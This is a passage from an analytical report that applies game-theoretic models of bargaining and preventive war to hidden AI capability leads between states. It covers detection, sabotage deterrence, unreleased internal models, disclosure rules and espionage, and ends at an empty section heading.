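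Dong applies this to two negotiations involving Japan. In 1903, Russian diplomats answered Japanese proposals slowly, blaming bureaucratic procedure, illness in the royal family and the emperor's holiday plans. The Japanese were patient at first, then decided that Russia was buying time to strengthen its forces in the region, and went to war in 1904. In 1915, Japan presented China with the Twenty-One Demands, which would have given it control of vital functions of the Chinese government. The Chinese foreign minister, Lu Tseng-Tsiang, stalled by pleading ill health and having his staff serve tea and cigarettes at weeks of three-hour meetings, while other diplomats rallied support abroad. Japan did not think China's position was likely to improve, so it kept talking and eventually dropped its most objectionable demands.

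Fearon traced the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to Russia's low opinion of the Japanese army, while Dong attributes it to Japan's suspicion that power was shifting in Russia's favour. Both may be right, as it is hard to trace a war to one cause.

In the model, both sides see the rise once it is complete, so it fits hidden capability that still needs deployment better than hidden capability that already works. The model suggests that a government with a low estimate of its rival's secret progress will accept many reasons for delaying the start of talks on inspections. Those reasons may be true, and a developer still testing an AI model for safety would give the same ones.

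### When states are unsure of future shifts

Dong finds that uncertainty can help a power shift pass peacefully, and research on states that don't know how fast power will shift has reached a similar result. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a 2017 article by Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub, drops the usual assumption that states know and anticipate shifts in power. In its model, states estimate future shifts from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities, and keep updating those estimates. Commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than standard models predict, and a sudden advantage is less of a threat to peace. Bas and Schub report support for this in tests on power shifts and wars between states.

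A small calculation suggests why doubt could have this effect. If a state will see the outcome in the next round, Powell's condition depends on the shift it expects. A state that is unsure whether its rival has a store worth 0.12 would have to be about 88% confident that the store exists and is about to be released before a breakdown became certain. Few governments would be that confident about a foreign laboratory.

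Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, is more pessimistic. In her model, a government offers rebels a share of a country's resources, and then a random shock makes the rebels stronger or weaker. Both sides see the shock, and either can reject the agreed split and fight, which destroys part of the resources. Taylor asks when there is a split that both sides will honour whatever the shock.

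If war destroys 30% of the resources and the two sides start with equal chances of winning, her equations imply that the government can keep the peace by giving the rebels 35% when no shock is possible. If a shock could raise the rebels' chance of winning to 60%, the government must give them 42%. At about 71%, each side would need half to be sure of keeping the peace, and beyond that no split guarantees it. The government may stop guaranteeing peace even before that point, if a safe split would require giving up too much. It then keeps more for itself and accepts some risk of war. As uncertainty grows, it takes a larger share and war becomes steadily more likely.

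The two models differ most in what can happen after the surprise. Bas and Schub let states revise their estimates as events unfold, whereas Taylor's game ends with a single decision to honour the split or fight. Taylor attributes conflict in her model partly to the fact that neither side can renegotiate after the shock. If they could, the government would offer the rebels exactly what they could expect to get from a war with their new strength, and it would cover this offer with what it saved by avoiding the war.

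Bas and Schub also make a different comparison from Taylor. They ask whether uncertain states fight less than states that foresee a shift perfectly, while Taylor asks whether an agreement becomes less safe as uncertainty grows. Both answers could be correct. An AI agreement with fixed limits and no provision for review would resemble Taylor's game, while one with regular renegotiation would be closer to the conditions Bas and Schub describe.

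Neither model includes a lead that only one side knows about. Taylor's shock is visible to both sides, and Bas and Schub's states estimate the future from capabilities they can observe. In an AI rivalry, the public record may be out of date. If a rival's public releases lag exactly twelve months behind its actual capabilities, a state watching them will get the speed of the shift right, at 0.01 a month, but the current balance wrong by 0.12. If the rival is hiding more each month, the state will get the speed wrong as well. Updating its estimates more often from the same releases won't fix either error.

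Better information about the present should help, but the effect depends on which side receives it. In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026), improving one party's information initially makes peace more likely if both start equally well informed, but even a small improvement can make peace less likely if they start unequally informed. It is still unknown whether that harm can grow large enough to cancel the earlier gain.

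## Acting on suspicion of a hidden programme

A government that suspects its rival has decided to build a hidden capability can attack while the work is unfinished instead of waiting to bargain over the result. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models this choice. It starts from the observation that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make, not from economic growth. Because the state chooses to invest, a rival's threat may deter it and prevent the shift without fighting.

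### The decision to arm and the decision to strike

One state, the target, decides whether to arm. Arming lowers its payoff by k and takes a period to produce anything. The rival cannot see the decision, but if the target is arming, the rival gets clear evidence with probability s. In all other cases the evidence is unclear. The rival then either strikes, which ends any programme, or offers terms. If it leaves a programme alone, the target is stronger in the next period and the rival has to offer more.

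Let E be the value of those better terms, which the target gains and the rival loses. Let C be what the rival gives up by striking when it could have settled. Because the rival makes the offers, the target gets no more from a deal than from fighting until its power grows. A strike therefore leaves the target no worse off than a deal would have, so the target risks only k by arming.

Take E = 0.30, C = 0.15 and k = 0.05, as shares of what is at stake. With clear evidence the rival strikes, because losing 0.15 is better than losing 0.30. Suppose it does nothing when the evidence is unclear. The target then gets away with arming with probability 1 − s, so arming is worthwhile only if (1 − s)E is greater than k. Peace holds if

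(1 − s)E ≤ k

With these numbers, s must be at least 0.83, so the rival has to catch five programmes in six.

When detection is worse than that, neither side can follow a fixed policy. If the rival always ignored unclear evidence, the target would always arm, and the rival would then do better to strike. If the rival always struck, the target would have no reason to arm, and the rival would be paying for a war that prevented nothing. In equilibrium each side is unpredictable to just the degree that leaves the other indifferent. The target arms with probability

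C / [(1 − s)E + sC]

and the rival keeps the peace after unclear evidence with probability

k / [(1 − s)E]

At s = 0.5, the target arms with probability 2/3, and the rival keeps the peace after unclear evidence with probability 1/3. On average, the target arms in six of every nine such crises. The rival catches it in three of those and strikes. In the other three the evidence is unclear, and the rival strikes twice and lets one programme succeed. In the remaining three crises the target is not arming, but the rival sees the same unclear evidence and again strikes twice. Preventive war therefore occurs in seven of the nine crises, and two of those wars hit a state that was not arming.

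These probabilities change with the quality of intelligence, and not in the way one might expect.

| Chance of detecting a programme (s) | Target arms | Preventive war | Share of wars against a state that was not arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 83% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 78% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 72% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | no wars |

Better intelligence hardly reduces the number of wars until it is good enough to deter arming altogether, at which point the number drops to zero. Before that, it mainly means that more of the wars are fought against targets that really are arming. The target also arms more often as detection improves. When the rival rarely misses a programme, unclear evidence is more reassuring, so the rival would stop striking on it unless arming became more common. The sudden drop to zero depends on both sides knowing every number exactly. A real government would only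 have a rough idea of its own s, let alone its rival's k.

### Why poor information does the damage

The target in this model has the usual commitment problem, since it cannot bind itself not to arm. But this does not matter at s = 1, because the rival would see the programme and stop it, so the target never starts one. Debs and Monteiro conclude that commitment problems cause war over chosen shifts in power only if information is poor.

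Fully informed states still fight in Powell's model, but the shift in power there isn't a choice, so the rising state can't refrain from it. Whether openness helps therefore depends on how much of the shift is a choice. The rival's threat must also be credible. If C were greater than E, the rival would tolerate even a proven programme, so the target would arm and the rival would concede the difference peacefully.

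Unseen choices can also lead to war by another route. In *War as a Stick* (Leventoğlu 2011), a state chooses whether to take an action that makes a favourable shift in power more likely. Its opponent never sees the action, but both sides see the resulting balance of power. The model always has a peaceful equilibrium in which the state takes the action every time. It can also have another equilibrium in which the state never takes the action, because its opponent fights whenever the balance moves against it.

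Suppose the balance can be 0.50 or 0.58, and that the higher figure occurs 60% of the time if the state acts and 10% if it doesn't. Each side's cost of fighting is 0.05, and the state gets nine-tenths of the surplus from any settlement. The opponent averages 0.412 per round in the peaceful equilibrium and 0.451 in the violent one, so it prefers the violent one even though it fights in one round out of ten. Each time, it knows that the state did nothing wrong, but it fights because a reputation for overlooking chance shifts would encourage the state to cause them deliberately.

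Leventoğlu notes that the fighting can represent other costly measures, such as sanctions. For instance, a government could restrict chip exports after any sudden advance by its rival, without asking what caused it. But both sides would gain by skipping each fight when it came due, so if they can renegotiate at that point, only the peaceful equilibrium survives.

### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the US-led invasion of Iraq, in which a powerful state attacked a much weaker one on ambiguous evidence that it was arming. United Nations inspectors, who had left Iraq in December 1998, returned in November 2002 and visited several hundred sites. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix, whose inspectors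 were looking for chemical and biological weapons, said the remaining work would take months. The invasion began on 20 March. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

In the model, inspections that find nothing lower suspicion without removing it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance of a programme, and its inspectors would find an active one 80% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to 17%. Striking is worthwhile whenever suspicion exceeds C/E, where C is the expected cost of war. At C = 0.15 and E = 0.30 the threshold is 50%, so the government holds back. If it expects to win easily and puts C at 0.03, the threshold falls to 10%, and it attacks even though it believes the other state probably has no programme.

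Debs and Monteiro draw the general conclusion that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that isn't arming. In the worked example with s = 0.5, cutting C from 0.15 to 0.05 lowers the chance of war only from 78% to 71%. But the target now arms just two times in seven, and two wars in three are against a state that didn't arm.

The model explains the weakness of the evidence against Iraq better than it explains what Washington believed. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies, stated that Iraq was reconstituting its nuclear programme, though the State Department's analysts dissented. The estimate was a false alarm, which cannot happen in the model because clear evidence appears there only when the target really is arming.

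False alarms make peace harder to sustain than the formula suggests. If the target were certain never to arm, the rival would dismiss every alarm as false, and the target could then arm without being struck, so some arming must remain. Suppose the rival detects 90% of real programmes, enough for peace in the original model, but also gets a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no programme. With the other numbers unchanged, the target arms about 5% of the time and the rival strikes in about 9% of crises, half the time against a target that isn't arming.

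### What changes when the programme is an AI model

A state can see its rival's investment in AI but has to guess what that investment has produced. This reverses Leventoğlu's model, in which the opponent sees the result and has to guess at the action. For AI, s is best read as the chance of discovering that a visible investment has produced a large and threatening advantage.

That makes deterrence harder. A government cannot credibly threaten to punish every large AI investment while making such investments itself. Commercial demand also lowers the cost of arming. A developer that would have bought the chips anyway pays only for the secrecy and the extra work, so k may be very small. If k falls from 0.05 to 0.01, s has to rise from 0.83 to 0.97. If the project would pay for itself commercially, k is negative, and threatening to take away only E cannot deter it.

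A hidden AI programme is probably also harder to detect than a nuclear one. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, contrasts nuclear weapons, which need enrichment plants and leave radiological signatures, with advanced AI, which needs computing power, electricity and expertise. Dozens of facilities around the world already have these. From outside, training a model for military planning may look much like training a customer-service assistant.

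Debs and Monteiro also treat arming as a yes-or-no choice, but a state can invest in AI by degrees. With E = 0.30 and C = 0.15, a target could settle for a programme worth 0.15, and its rival would not strike even with proof. Like a shift below Powell's threshold, a programme of that size need not end bargaining. The difficulty comes when the rival can see that a programme exists but not how big it is. If the programme is equally likely to be worth 0.10 or 0.40, the average is 0.25, so the rival strikes. Half the time, it loses 0.15 by striking to avoid a loss of 0.10.

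A sharp threshold in AI capabilities would restore something like the yes-or-no choice. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, rejects the idea of such a threshold for artificial superintelligence (ASI). It argues that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically give the United States supremacy, because supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities. If that is right, a government has less reason to strike at a particular moment, but its spies also have no clear event to look for.

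Finally, a state has options with a lower C than war, such as sabotaging a training run. A low C leads to more action against states with no hidden programme, as in the case of Iraq. Leaving an agreement has an even lower C. It doesn't stop the suspected programme, but it frees the state to start its own. If leaving has a C of 0.02 and recovers 0.10 of what the state would otherwise lose, it is worthwhile when suspicion is above 20%, compared with 50% for preventive war.

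### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out the best-known proposal for deterring AI programmes. It is called "mutually assured AI malfunction", after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by means that could range from quietly corrupting a training run to bombing a data centre. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter states from trying. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*.

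Debs and Monteiro's condition shows how well the sabotage has to work. A successful preventive war removes all of the target's gain. If sabotage removes only a fraction e, and s is the chance of detection, the target is deterred only if (1 − se)E ≤ k. In the worked example, this means that s times e must be at least 0.83. Detecting nine programmes in ten and destroying nine-tenths of the gain gives only 0.81. If sabotage halves the gain, the target goes ahead even when it is certain to be caught. Damage to the target's ordinary business would strengthen the deterrent, and so would the fear of escalation, though that fear also makes the saboteur hesitate.

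*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* finds the proposal compelling but would replace the threats with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Other critics doubt that powerful states have the foresight to consider aggressive measures against a racing rival. An article in AI Frontiers, which defends the proposal, replies that intelligence services need little reason to spy on rival AI projects and that military cyber units prepare attacks on foreign technology even when the stakes are low. It adds that Chinese analysts are probably as aware of AI's importance as American ones.

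States will probably look for hidden programmes, but they may not find them. IAPS thinks China could probably track American projects. But the two sides may not be equally good at detection, and a rival can deter a state from running a hidden programme only if it is likely to detect it.

### Who would attack, and on what evidence

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of preventive war over AGI to be low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version from the American research organisation RAND, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks.

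A state that already had AGI would fit Debs and Monteiro's model fairly well. It might expect a strike to do it little harm and the loss of its monopoly to do it great harm, so its C would be low and its E high. Like the United States in 2003, it would be a strong state unsure what a weaker one was building, and it would need little evidence to act.

In the newsletter *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the RAND paper's four main variables: the nature of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of preventive strategies, their costs, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The quality of intelligence isn't listed separately, but it must affect at least the first two, since a government needs information to estimate a shift and to find what it wants to destroy. RAND considers an attack most likely if leaders expect AGI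 to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover lead.

Clark warns that advisers who tell leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. In the worked example, raising the E that both sides believe in from 0.30 to 0.50 raises the detection rate needed for peace from 0.83 to 0.90. In a RAND exercise reported in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players who saw a first-mover advantage likewise urged a more aggressive response. But the decisions were simulated, and it is easier to recommend aggression when nobody can retaliate.

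*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains opposing views on how much uncertainty matters. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long ambiguous period before AGI, when states misjudge each other's capabilities, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is itself a danger, because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Speed also gives a rival less time to detect a programme before it matures, so in Debs and Monteiro's model a faster race helps only if it is also more transparent.

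Karl Mueller's chapter in the same collection stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. He lists concealing AI facilities among the ways a state can make an attack look unlikely to succeed. This works if the rival knows about the programme but cannot find the buildings. If the rival is unsure whether a programme exists, concealment lowers s and gives the rival more reason to strike. Mueller adds that an attacker might hide its role in cyber operations, sabotage or assassination, which would make the attacker hard to deter by threatening retaliation.

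Fearon, also writing in the collection, doubts that AGI would let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or build a perfect defence against them. If leaders agree, C between nuclear powers remains enormous and preventive war makes sense only for an enormous E. But a government could agree with Fearon and still worry that its rival did not.

Another response is to make a rival's success matter less. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down. In the model, this reduces E. If E fell from 0.30 to 0.12, a strike costing 0.15 would no longer be worthwhile, even against a proven programme. The target would know this and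 would go ahead with arming, since 0.12 still exceeds the 0.05 cost of doing so.

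## Models that exist but have not been released

A developer can use an AI model for weeks or months before anyone outside the company knows that it exists. If the developer's government could draw on that model in a crisis, that time adds to the hidden lead, L. Developers disclosed enough in 2026 for a rough comparison between these periods and the leads at which a low offer became worthwhile in the earlier worked examples.

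### From training to release

A model becomes usable gradually and can be good enough to use before its training ends. Its developer trains it to predict text (pretraining), then to follow instructions and carry out tasks (post-training), and saves copies along the way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, calls these copies snapshots. Most of the results in the card come from the final snapshot, but Anthropic's staff began working with an earlier one.

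Before giving a new model to all its staff, a developer may check that it won't damage the company's own systems. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of this kind for the first time with Mythos Preview. OpenAI requires models like GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. This evaluation tests whether the model behaves as its developer intends.

Before a developer releases a model, its employees use it for engineering and for research on later models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) puts this phase at weeks or months. Its definition of internal use also includes in-house versions of public models that have extra capabilities or weaker safety filters. So a company's in-house version of a public model may be more capable than the version the public uses.

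Outside testers usually get access before the public does, and a developer may then let in a few partners or go straight to paying customers. Before anyone outside the company has access, very little is visible from outside. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) observed that the public learns what a system can do around the time of its release, and that it was unclear whether companies assessed their internal systems in the same way. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without putting it on general sale.

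### Cases with dates

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. It limited access to partner organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Anthropic's most recent Risk Report, which it publishes regularly on the dangers of its models, covered no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. A foreign analyst who read Anthropic's safety documents in March would have thought the company was at least one model behind where it was.

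The public knew about GPT-6 Astra before its release because OpenAI announced a pause in part of the work. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported the pause on 10 August. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that it would first give the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It launched Astra on 3 September. Fast Company Middle East reported that a limited set of organisations got access that day and that paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days.

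OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the company dropped the plan on 28 September, after internal tests. OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

Some models became known through their results. OpenAI said in September that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Anthropic announced on 10 August, in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), that an unreleased research version of Claude had made progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.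 The model had raised the known minimum share of certain numbers that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

| Model | Earliest known use or testing | First public account | Release | Known interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use from 24 February 2026 | 7 April | 7 April, to selected partners for cybersecurity | 1.4 months from internal use to disclosure |
| GPT-6 Astra | In training by early August | By 10 August | 3 September, to some organisations, then to paying users | At least 0.8 months from disclosure to release |
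| GPT-6.1 Astra | Under test by late September | By 28 September | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | About 1.6 months from shelving to the replacement |
| Research version of Claude | By 10 August | 10 August | No release known by 24 November | 3.5 months, if no release came in between |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By September | September | Still unreleased on 24 November | At least 1.8 months since disclosure |
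| OpenAI's next internal model | By 22 November | 22 November | None at that date | Not yet measurable |

Only the figure for Mythos Preview starts when staff began using the model. Most of the others start when the public first heard of the model they cover, so they leave out any earlier internal use.

The last row comes from a chart in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), where OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal measurements of how accurately its models predict the next piece of a text after pretraining. Raschka (2026) called the disclosure rare in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The chart included an unreleased model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz read the chart as showing a further gap between that model and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had been on sale for five days.

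Even a new release therefore doesn't let the public catch up with the developer. OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, six days before it released the first version. A developer that finishes a new model every two months and holds each one back for two months is always one model ahead of its customers.

Nobody outside the companies can count the models that developers have never mentioned. The six in the table are a poor sample, because we know about them only from what their developers chose to announce. The average of their delays would not show how long a company could keep a model secret if it wanted to. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first "externally released" model to reach the company's High level for AI self-improvement. That wording leaves open whether an internal model reached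 that level earlier.

### What the delays mean for bargaining

A lead can stop being hidden before the model is released. Mythos Preview was secret for 1.4 months and was still not generally available afterwards. Once its system card was published, any government could read that the model existed and roughly what it could do.

A hidden lead of 1.4 months is well below the 4.3 months at which a low offer became worthwhile in the main example. But that threshold falls to 0.9 months when the joint loss from breakdown is small (0.02), and to 1.1 months when the joint loss is 0.10 and the uninformed state puts the chance of a hidden lead at only 10%. So even the short delay that Anthropic disclosed could matter to an agreement that a state can leave with little loss, or to a rival that thinks secret progress unlikely.

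The time a model is kept secret can also understate the hidden lead, L. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview's gains were above its previous trend. If those gains equalled four months of ordinary progress, the hidden lead was four months, even though the model was secret for only six weeks. The model's most important new ability could be used inside the laboratory, so it could have added to power before any release.

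A hidden model can also speed up the shift in the balance of power. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as upstream of public systems, because companies use their best models to build the next ones. Suppose a model secretly raises the monthly shift from 0.01 to 0.015. After six months the balance has moved by 0.09, but a rival that projects the old trend expects 0.06. The error of 0.03 equals three months of movement at the old rate, and it grows until the rival notices the faster pace.

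The delays could become much longer. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies hold models far more powerful than those they have released, and that some colleagues want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. One idea is to give customers products built with these models but not the models themselves. The sources are anonymous, many of them are worried about safety, and "far more powerful" does not show how many months ahead the unreleased models are. But if companies kept their frontier models internal, rivals could no longer use new releases to judge how fast the best models were improving.

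### Why released models are a poor guide to the lead

Analysts usually measure the AI gap between countries by how long one country's released models take to match the other's on public tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In October 2025 it had estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. Both estimates predate every model in the table.

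They also describe only what the public can see. Let V be the visible lag, D₁ the time for which the leading country's developers hold a model before releasing it, and D₂ the same delay in the following country. The lag between the two countries' internal models is then

V + D₁ − D₂

Suppose V is seven months. If American developers hold their models for 1.4 months and Chinese developers release theirs immediately, the internal lag is 8.4 months. If Chinese developers instead hold theirs for five months, the lag is 3.4 months. With the balance shifting by 0.01 a month, the two cases differ by 0.05, which is half the joint cost in the main example. If each delay could be up to six months, the internal lag could be anywhere from one to thirteen months.

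Every model in the table is American, but Chinese developers may also hold models back. Several, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Outsiders can then examine a released model closely, but they can't tell from it when the developer first used it or what the developer has built since. If the American government took a run of open releases as evidence of openness, it might badly underestimate D₂.

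The formula assumes that every model is eventually released. Comparisons of public models leave out those that stay internal, so V reflects the strongest models that companies were willing to release. Withholding models can also lengthen the true lag if developers in the following country learn partly by training on released models' answers. A widening visible gap could then partly reflect their loss of access.

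A laboratory's published internal measurements may not show a rival how capable its models are. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, because most of the company's gains in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A rival that watched only this measure would have concluded that OpenAI had made little progress. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* adds that no equivalent figures are available from other laboratories, and that differences in training data and in how text is split up could make the scores hard to compare.

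### Companies know, but governments bargain

The bargaining models treat each state as a single actor. In the derivation with a hidden lead, the rival government knows whether it is ahead. With AI, each company knows only about its own models, and its government may not know about the unreleased ones. The country's position depends on the strongest model that any of its companies has. If three companies each had an independent 30% chance of holding a hidden advantage, the chance that at least one did would be about 66%. A government that had asked only one of them could easily misjudge its country's position.

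Some officials see unreleased models. Anthropic's outside testers for Mythos Preview included government organisations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute in its table of contents, so a British agency examined an American model. But a tester sees one version for a limited time, and the technical agency then has to pass its results to the negotiators. Evaluators stationed permanently inside the companies would see more.

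Agreement can be easier when a government doesn't know its own side's position. In the earlier example with a possible advantage of 0.10, talks failed 30% of the time when the rival government knew whether it was ahead, and never when neither side knew. Suppose there is an even chance that the company has told its government, which could use the model if talks failed. The other state's best offer is still 0.48, the same as when neither side knows. A government that knows it is ahead will refuse that offer, so talks fail 15% of the time.

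This calculation means that informing only one government can introduce private information where there was none. The timing matters too, since a company might brief its government just before talks that both sides had planned using public knowledge. But the calculation shouldn't be taken as advice to keep governments uninformed, because a government that doesn't know what its companies can do may also fail to notice theft, misuse or an accident.

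A foreign intelligence service could learn about a company's model before the company's own government does. The foreign state could then still offer that government 0.48 of the stake. The government would accept because it does not know about the model, although its true position would justify at least 0.55. Negotiations would not break down, but the company's government, despite being in the stronger position, would unknowingly give up at least 0.07 of the stake. If it later found out, it would want to reopen the terms.

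### What developers must report

According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI create duties to make non-public reports on the internal use of AI models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* explains that these frameworks require developers to plan how to manage the risks of internal use, carry out those plans, and report on their safeguards and the remaining risks.

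California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. A quarterly schedule could miss a case like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used internally for only six weeks before announcing it. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

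The European code is voluntary, and companies that sign it report to the European Commission's AI Office. The EU's AI Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, and it exempts models used only for research, development or prototyping before that point. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that the line between exempt research and regulated deployment is blurred, so a system used daily inside a company can escape the rules altogether. This gap matters because a company can gain a large advantage from a model it uses only for AI research.

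None of these reports goes to a rival state. The Chinese government can read what American companies choose to publish, but it doesn't receive the summaries sent to California or the EU. The officials who do receive them aren't the ones who negotiate with China, so a European regulator or a Californian emergency agency could know more about an American company's internal model than American diplomats do.

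What the reports cover also matters, because a government could know that a company has sensible safeguards without knowing whether its best model is one month or six months ahead of the public ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* finds no standard procedure for reporting on unreleased models, and proposes that developers disclose the models' capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. The information on capabilities would help most in estimating L, but it is also what companies would least want competitors to see, and a regulator that collected it from every developer would become an attractive target for spies.

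### Leaks and espionage

Much of what outsiders know about unreleased models comes from people who were not speaking for the company. Mills's article relies on such sources. In November an Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, announced on his personal website that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that he had written to the company's chief executive beforehand about going public, and that Anthropic declined to comment. Mills reports that Alpöge used an unreleased research version of Claude. His decision to go public therefore gave outsiders information about an internal model that Anthropic had not announced.

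Leaks are often vague or wrong. The aggregator gentic.news relayed a report that OpenAI had finished a model code-named Spud, later named GPT-5.5, and that the chief executive had told staff to expect it within weeks. The page called it a successor to the GPT-4 series, although OpenAI had released GPT-5 long before. A government reading such a page would learn that a model was coming but little about how capable it was.

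Even so, unreliable leaks can make bargaining safer. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a state has a hidden lead, and that the press reports a lead 80% of the time when it exists and 30% of the time when it doesn't. The uninformed state should then raise its estimate to 53% after a report and lower it to 11% if there is no report.

If the possible lead is six months and the other numbers match the main example, then without press coverage the state makes a low offer and talks fail 30% of the time. With press coverage, it makes a safe offer after a report and a low offer otherwise. Talks then fail only when a lead exists and the press has missed it, which happens 6% of the time.

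The same leaks do harm when the possible lead is three months. If leaks were impossible, the state would always make the safe offer and talks would never fail. Because leaks are possible, the absence of press reports lowers the state's estimate of its rival's lead enough to make a low offer worthwhile, and talks fail 6% of the time. A rival that knew this might also plant or suppress stories.

Spies could provide better information than the press. A government that learns of a hidden lead from them can make a safe offer without explaining why, so it doesn't have to reveal its source and its rival doesn't have to admit to the lead. But spies often learn about something other than what a finished model can do. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software that Google uses to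 run its AI data centres. Such secrets would help a rival build models but reveal little about the models Google has built.

*The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system the previous year and taken details of the company's technology from an employee forum. OpenAI told its staff but not the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. If OpenAI was wrong, a foreign state could have learned about its work while the American government didn't know of the theft.

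For Astra and similar models, OpenAI describes stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does, and encryption of saved copies. These measures protect against theft and the model's own misbehaviour, but they also make it harder for a rival's spies to find out how far ahead OpenAI is.

A state that stole the weights of its rival's best model could test the model to learn how strong it was, and could also run it. If it had enough chips to run the model on the same scale as its rival, the hidden lead would largely disappear without either side conceding anything. With fewer chips, it would close only part of the gap. If the theft went unnoticed, the victim would go on bargaining as though it still had its whole lead.

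## Abilities that tests have not brought out

A government that got hold of its rival's best model would still have to test the model to find out what it could do, and the results would depend partly on how well the government ran the tests. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do with better prompting, tools, computing budget or further training. Developers have this problem with their own models too, so a company can have a capability in its model for months without knowing it.

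### What goes into a score

Every test of a language model involves more than the model itself. The tester writes a prompt, which is the instructions the model receives, and decides which tools the model can use, such as a program for running code. The tester also sets a computing budget, which limits how much the model can reason before it acts. Ordinary software, called a harness or scaffold, passes the task to the model, carries out the model's actions and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. A developer can also keep training a model after people have started using it.

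A better choice at any of these points can raise the score, so a fairly earned score is a lower bound on the model's abilities, which may be a good deal greater. Researchers were already studying such improvements in 2023, when Tom Davidson and colleagues published *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, about techniques that developers can apply after a model's main training run.

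### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

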